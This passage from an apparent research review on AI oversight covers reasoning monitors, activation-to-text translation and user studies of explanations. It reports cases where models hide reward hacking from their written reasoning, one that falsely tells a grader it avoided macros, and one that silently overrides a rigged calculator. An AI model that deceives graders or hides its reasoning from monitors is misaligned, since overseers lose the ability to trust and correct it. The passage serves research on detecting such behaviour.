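Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

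| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The measures in the first two rows moved in opposite directions, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, there would be 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46, while those the model openly discussed would fall only from 89 to 80. Reading the reasoning would still expose most of the hacks, but it would be a poor way to tell whether training was reducing them.

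In a comparable run without this penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Some models can also adjust their written reasoning on request. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability. When a model can do this, the absence of a suspicious plan from its reasoning is weaker evidence that the model has no such plan, though the ability does not show that it is hiding anything.

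### Translating internal activity into text

If the written reasoning may leave out the plan, an overseer can look for it in the network. Probes are of limited use if the overseer does not know what to look for. A newer method produces a description in ordinary language without anyone choosing the concepts first.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first copy, V, receives a list of numbers h from inside the model under study and writes a description of it. The second copy, R, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

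‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original numbers and the recovered ones. A description that leaves out something important makes the numbers harder to recover. After training, the recovered numbers accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The formula does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model had processed, so that the descriptions would start out in plain English. They then tested whether the descriptions corresponded to anything the model used.

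One test reused the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions of the model's activity at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then used R to turn the original and edited descriptions back into numbers. They added the difference between the two sets of numbers to the model's activity at the line break. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". Some of the lines were odd, so the edit did not always give the model a coherent new plan.

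Another test concerned a motive that the model left out of its answer. The instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activity did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting difference to the model's activity, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change had less effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably altered what the model took to be rewarded and not just the word it was about to write.

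The same method revealed a deception during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros (shortcuts for repeated code), but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about how a grader would assess the task and saw the line as a way to mislead the grader. The model wrote none of this reasoning down.

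The main weakness is that the descriptions contain invented details. For the carrot poem, they referred to earlier lines that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared many descriptions with the texts the model had been reading. Statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about specific names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring points in the text. The researchers could not check statements about the model's intentions this way, because they had no record of those intentions.

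An overseer should therefore treat a description of a plan as a hypothesis to test by other means. The researchers did this in an experiment where they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the calculator but reported 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of the model's features confirmed this.

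The method also helped in a test with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI investigator the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue and conceal reward hacking. The investigator with the descriptions was better at finding the cause of the model's behaviour than investigators with other tools. It could succeed without seeing the training data.

Anthropic has reorganised its research partly around such tools. According to Lindsey, its interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of a network's mechanisms but now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activity into text is proving easier than giving a complete account, and monitors based on such translations already run on Anthropic's deployed models. Lindsey does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence. The team is also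 developing other ways to read concepts from the middle of a network, including one that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present as preliminary in *Circuits Updates*.

This falls short of the strictest version of the mechanistic view. The Sokoban researchers could trace how the network built its plan, while a translation may show that a model represents a rabbit or a grader but not how that representation formed. That may be enough for an overseer who wants to know what an agent is trying to do, if the translation is accurate.

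### Comparing the stated plan with the route taken

None of these experiments checks an agent's complete written plan against the actions that followed. A match alone would be weak evidence that the plan guided the actions. If a grid has only one sensible route, the agent will probably write that route and follow it, even if it ignores its own text when it moves.

A better test would use grids with several equally short routes. The agent would write its whole route before the first move. Researchers would also decode a route from its activity, with a probe or a translation, and record its moves. As a baseline, a second model that saw only the grid and the prompt would guess the route. The written plan would be informative to the extent that it predicted the agent's actual route better than this guess did.

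Prediction alone would not show what guides the agent, so the researchers would need to change the written and decoded plans separately. In some runs, they would replace the written route with an equally good one before the agent moved. In others, they would leave the text alone, edit the decoded route in the network's activity, and compare the results with those of random edits of the same size.

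| Does changing the text redirect the agent? | Does changing the decoded plan redirect it? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent follows its written plan, and the decoded plan is only a by-product |
| No | Yes | The plan is in the network, and the text is a commentary |
| Yes | Yes | The agent reads its written plan into its activity and acts on it there |
| No | No | The agent chooses each move afresh, or the researchers have not found its plan |

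The third result would be the most useful to an overseer, who could read the text and check it against the activity. The result might depend on the task, so the researchers would need to vary the difficulty. The work METR describes suggests that changing the text should matter more on grids too large for the model to solve without writing.

The researchers could put a useless key on one of the routes in the same grids. If the key made the agent choose that route more often, they could check whether its written plan mentioned the key as a reason. The agent might describe every move correctly but write only that it was taking a short route to the goal, leaving out the key's influence on its choice.

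## Do explanations help people identify the goal?

An explanation can describe an agent correctly and still leave the overseer with the wrong idea of its goal. Only tests with people can show whether this happens, and such tests are uncommon. The most direct is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, by Mark Towers and colleagues. They cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included user studies. They also note that most earlier tests asked people to predict an agent's next action rather than identify its goal.

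### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. Towers and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of four goals:

- Eat dots, with a reward of 1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts, with a reward of 1 for each.
- Survive, with a reward of 0.5 for every time step alive.
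- Lose a life quickly, with a reward of −0.5 for every time step alive.

They then recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a situation from the game with an explanation of what one of the agents would do there, and the participant chose that agent's goal from the list of four. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- A video from the agent's training that begins in a similar situation and shows what the agent did next.
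- A chart and a short text giving the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps.
- A sentence describing the agent's next action.
- A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the next action.

Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time. The table combines "confident" and "very confident" answers in one column, and the last column gives the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped.

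| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct among confident answers | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 56.8% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 36.7% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 27.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 23.9% | 3.23 |

Participants did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with 9 for the reward forecast, 8 for the next action and 5 for the saliency map. About 5 would be expected to do so by guessing.

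Even with the video, people often confused goals that call for similar play. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, slightly more people answered "energy pills and ghosts" than "dots". An agent eats dots on its way to an energy pill, so a short clip may fit both goals.

The reward forecast worked well for only one goal. Participants correctly identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, but were close to chance on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign. They had to infer the other goals from the size and frequency of the forecast rewards.

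When the explanation described the next action in words, participants identified the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time. This overstates how well they recognized that goal, because they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers (36%) across all agents. Someone who chose "survive" at random that often would be right about 36% of the time for this agent.

Saliency maps misled people, and the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen a network uses to pursue a goal differ from the parts people think are relevant to it, so a person who sees a highlighted dot concludes that dots are the agent's goal.

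The two better explanations are both about the agent's future, while the two worse ones are only about its next action. This fits the idea that a goal becomes apparent over many steps. But the best explanation was also a recording of the agent playing, and no group watched ordinary recordings for comparison. The study therefore can't show that people learned more about the goal from any of the methods than they would have from watching the agent.

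### Confidence without accuracy

Participants were poor judges of whether they had identified the goal. Their confidence did track accuracy with the video, where "unconfident" answers were right 31% of the time and "very confident" ones 60%. But with the next action in words, the 48 "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time, worse than guessing. People also rated that explanation almost as highly as the video for helping them understand the goal, although it barely improved on chance. A sentence about the next action is easy to follow, and participants seem to have mistaken following it for understanding the agent's goal.

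Towers and colleagues report the same pattern of low accuracy and high confidence in two earlier studies. One of them, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), used agents with different reward priorities. An overseer's feeling of having understood an agent is therefore weak evidence of actual understanding, and so are the satisfaction ratings that many studies collect.

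The Ms. Pacman study has weaknesses that could have lowered the scores. Some participants wrote that they found the task or the explanations confusing, and the study had no attention checks after the opening questions. The agents also sometimes pursued their own goals badly, which makes any goal harder to recognise. Better instructions might raise all four scores, but they seem unlikely to fix the problem with the saliency maps, where people consistently leaned towards wrong answers.

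### Judging a plan when the goal is known

Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the observer's model of the task. User studies of this approach test whether people can judge a plan. Sreedharan and colleagues ran two of these studies in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where a robot moves through a damaged building and a commander outside has an outdated map.

In one study, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve people could mark whatever they liked, and most often they marked every difference between the maps. Ten others were told to use as little information as possible. They mostly marked the smallest set of corrections that made the plan look best, which is what the research group's algorithm for minimally complete explanations computes. Hardly anyone in either condition restricted the corrections to the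 plan's own actions, an approach that can leave another plan looking better.

These results give the theory some support, but the researchers had first shown everyone how to annotate a map, so it is unclear whether people would explain plans this way unprompted. Participants also agreed more readily that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the plan's cost with a particular alternative's. Others left out facts that the commander could infer from watching the robot, such as that a corridor is open once the robot has driven down it.

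In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a map, a destination and the robot's plan, and had to say whether the plan was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The people who asked for explanations were usually right. They also tended to notice when an explanation showed only that the plan would work, not that it was the best.

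The researchers analysed only the cases in which people had asked for an explanation, and no group went without explanations, so the size of the benefit is unknown. When the plan looked inferior on their own map, participants still didn't ask for an explanation about 40% of the time, and they did ask about a third of the time when it already looked best. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an earlier account of the same experiments, adds that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener to ask than the other. Providing explanations only on request doesn't help an overseer who sees no reason to ask.

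In a larger study, *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) compared ways to present such corrections. Participants were given a delivery task with a deliberate error in the description, either a missing rule about where planes can fly or a wrong starting place for the package. They made a plan, received the correction as text or with diagrams, answered seven questions about it and then repaired their plan. The analysis covers 169 people.

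| | Diagrams | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Repaired the plan | 69.8% | 62.7% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. About a third of the participants failed to produce a working plan after receiving a correct explanation of their mistakes. Some of these failures were probably slips, because 11 people answered at least six questions correctly and still submitted a faulty plan. But the basic theory assumes that observers plan perfectly once they have the facts right, and many of these participants did not.

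None of these experiments involved a mistake about the goal. Kumar and colleagues place goals in the same category as starting conditions, but their experiments changed only the package's location.

### Learning a rule and finding a cause

User studies of explanations for learned behaviour measure different things again. *Bridging the Gap* uses concepts that people supply to explain why a suggested alternative fails. Sreedharan and colleagues first asked participants which of two explanations was more useful: one that named the concept responsible, such as a skull on the left, or one that just stated which action failed or what each step cost. Participants preferred the explanation that named the concept in 19 of 20 comparisons about failures and 16 of 20 about costs, even though it was longer. They rated the completeness of the explanations they had chosen at only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

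They then tested whether people learned anything from the explanations. Participants played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box, a rule they had to discover. Whenever they broke it, the game restarted and they saw an explanation.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing condition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
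| A saliency map that included the switch | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

This is a large effect on a real task, but the participants learned a rule of the game that the explanation more or less stated. They did not have to understand an agent, let alone infer its goal. All of them were graduate students, and the analysis leaves out 12 of the original 60 participants, who had not reported looking at the explanations.

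Singh and colleagues asked people to diagnose a failure, which is closer to an overseer's problem. Their 70 participants watched the coffee-making agents fail after someone had changed the layout. Everyone saw a video and four stills. For 37 of them, each still came with a generated picture of surroundings in which the agent would supposedly have acted correctly. Participants then chose an object and a description of what had happened to it, and had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the right combination.

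| What had changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A needed object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| A needed object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| A needed object was blocked | 62% | 27% |
| An unneeded object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four cases | 65% | 27% |

People shown the generated pictures took no longer and reported less mental effort. In the hardest case, the agent was relying on something irrelevant to its task, which also makes this case the most interesting one for an overseer. Nearly three quarters of participants missed this reliance even with the explanation.

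An ordinary picture of each agent's training layout might have worked as well. Singh and colleagues did not include a group that saw one, so it is unclear whether the world model added anything.

Participants who saw the generated pictures also reported more satisfaction and trust, after watching the agent fail in all four scenarios. Perhaps a failure seems less worrying when people know its cause. But trust is useful to an overseer only when the agent deserves it, and the study did not test whether participants could tell when the agent would succeed. Participants were also told that the agent's goal was to make coffee.

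### Choosing which behaviour to show

Since a video did best in the Ms. Pacman study, it matters which videos an overseer sees. Nobody can watch everything an agent does. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed summarising an agent by a few clips of its most important moments. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the measure of importance as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

where Q is the agent's Q-function, and the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. A state is important if the wrong choice there would be expensive.

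On the three-by-three grid, the robot starts in a corner where going up and going right are both worth 6, so the importance of that state is 0. In the middle of the top row, one move from the parcel, going right is worth 9 and going down into the puddle is worth 4, so the importance is 5. As the agent acts, the program keeps a fixed number of states, each with the moments around it. A more important new state replaces the least important one in the collection. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already kept, so that the summary does not fill up with near-identical states.

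*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that in earlier experiments, these summaries helped people judge what agents can do. But the summaries can look similar even when the agents differ greatly in overall ability. This is because different agents tend to find the same moments important, such as escaping from danger, and may handle them alike.

This weakness is worse for identifying goals than for judging ability. In CoinRun, the worst mistakes are running into monsters and lava. A summary would probably show the agent jumping over them, which it would do whether its goal was the coin or the right-hand end of the level. A level with the coin off to one side might not count as important, because the agent's value estimate did not depend on the coin. A summary based on the agent's own estimates may therefore leave out what the overseer cares about.

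In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) instead choose examples for what they reveal about the goal. Their robot is a simulated self-driving car whose reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars, with weights θ that determine how it trades them off. The program models an observer who starts with many candidate weights and updates their probabilities after each example. It then picks the driving situations that would make the true weights most probable to that observer.

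An observer can tell a cautious car from an aggressive one by watching it merge next to another car, because the cautious car brakes and the aggressive one cuts in. On an empty road, both drive the same way.

A perfect observer would rule out any weights under which the car's behaviour was not exactly optimal. People cannot do this, so the researchers also modelled observers who judge approximately. In one version, the probability of an example under candidate weights is proportional to exp(−λd), where d is the distance between what the car did and what it would have done with those weights, and λ sets how sensitive the observer is to that distance. If two candidates start out equally likely and the wrong one has λd = 2, the probability of the true one rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A perfect observer would already be certain and need no further example, but a real person might still be unsure.

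The researchers then tested whether people could predict the car's behaviour in new situations. Examples chosen for one of the approximate observers helped significantly more than those chosen for the perfect observer, but examples chosen for the other approximate observers showed no clear gain. People also did better when the examples covered every kind of manoeuvre. Those who had only seen the car cut in did not reliably work out when it would hold back. The best results came from combining the successful observer model with full coverage.

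Predicting behaviour in new situations is a better test of understanding than naming a goal from a list, because a wrong idea of the goal will eventually produce a wrong prediction. But this way of choosing examples has a drawback for oversight, because the program needs the true weights in order to pick examples that reveal them. If a trained network's goal is in doubt, an overseer could choose situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, but could not know which candidate the examples should favour.

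Merker and colleagues also measured understanding without ratings. In their robot-arm study, they trained a reward function on each person's new demonstrations and scored the movements it selected against the true reward. A person who misunderstood what the robot was uncertain about would have given demonstrations that did little to reduce that uncertainty.

### Letting people ask for clips

The overseer can also choose what to watch. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that searches recordings of an agent for clips matching a description. In the paper's simulated motorway, a user chooses a starting situation, an ending situation and a condition on what happens in between from drop-down menus. For example, the user might request clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, staying behind a car throughout. The system translates this query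 into temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and finds the clips that satisfy it. The menus allow 30,000 different queries.

People without training in logic could use it. The analysis included 38 of the 40 recruits. They matched queries to clips and descriptions well above chance on all six questions, with around 90% correct on four. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

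In a second experiment, 13 graduate students had to find a hidden fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, when a different policy took over and tried to cause collisions. The students watched two clips of the fault, proposed what triggered it, and then investigated, eight with the query system and five with HIGHLIGHTS clips.

Four of the eight query users ended with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched summaries. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in how they worked. Six of the eight query users revised their hypotheses, and four of those six improved their score. Only one of the HIGHLIGHTS users revised a hypothesis, and made it worse. Three of the five abandoned a correct hypothesis for a vaguer one. One complained that even 100 videos would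 not help, because they needed to refute an idea and the clips kept showing the same behaviour.

This exercise resembles the search for an unwanted goal more than most of the others, because participants had to form their own hypotheses. But they knew from the start that a fault existed. For the main task, they also knew that the faulty policy was trying to collide with other cars, so they were looking only for when the goal changed.

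A query can only find things the agent has already done, and it can only use terms that the designers put in the menus. An overseer of the CoinRun agent could ask for clips in which the agent passes the coin and keeps going right. A search of recordings from the training levels would find none, because reaching the coin ends the level. The overseer might be reassured, even though none of those levels could have shown the problem.

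### From a list of goals to a real test

Goals are unusually easy to see in games such as Ms. Pacman and in a short motorway drive, because a few seconds can contain a whole attempt. An agent that works on software for a day may do nothing distinctive for hours. It is hard to say how well these percentages would carry over to such an agent, but they are probably too optimistic.

Choosing from a list of answers makes the task even easier. Participants in the Ms. Pacman study knew that one of four goals was correct. If an agent had pursued a goal not on the list, every participant would have answered incorrectly, and many would still have been confident in their answers.

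To settle the matter, researchers could use the CoinRun agents proposed earlier, which share a training reward but have learned different goals. They would assign people at random to one of four groups:

- One group watches ordinary recordings of the agent.
- One watches the same recordings with an explanation.
- One watches them with an explanation made for a different agent.
- One can choose new levels and watch what the agent does in them.

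All groups would have the same amount of time. The third group serves as a placebo control. If its members became as confident as the second group, the confidence would come from having an explanation and not from its content.

Participants would describe the goal in their own words before seeing any list of candidate goals. They would then predict what the agent would do in new levels where the candidate goals conflict, and give a probability for each prediction. The researchers could score each prediction by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence raises this penalty. Someone who always says 90% but is right half the time has an average penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for someone equally accurate who says 50%.

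The study would have to be much larger than most of those above. Each group would need nearly 400 people, making one prediction each, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% correct at the usual 5% significance level. Asking each person for several predictions would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together.

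If the second group predicted no better than the first, the explanations would have added nothing beyond what people learned from watching the agent, however much people liked them. If the fourth group did best, overseers would gain more from a simulator they can alter than from an explanation of recorded behaviour.
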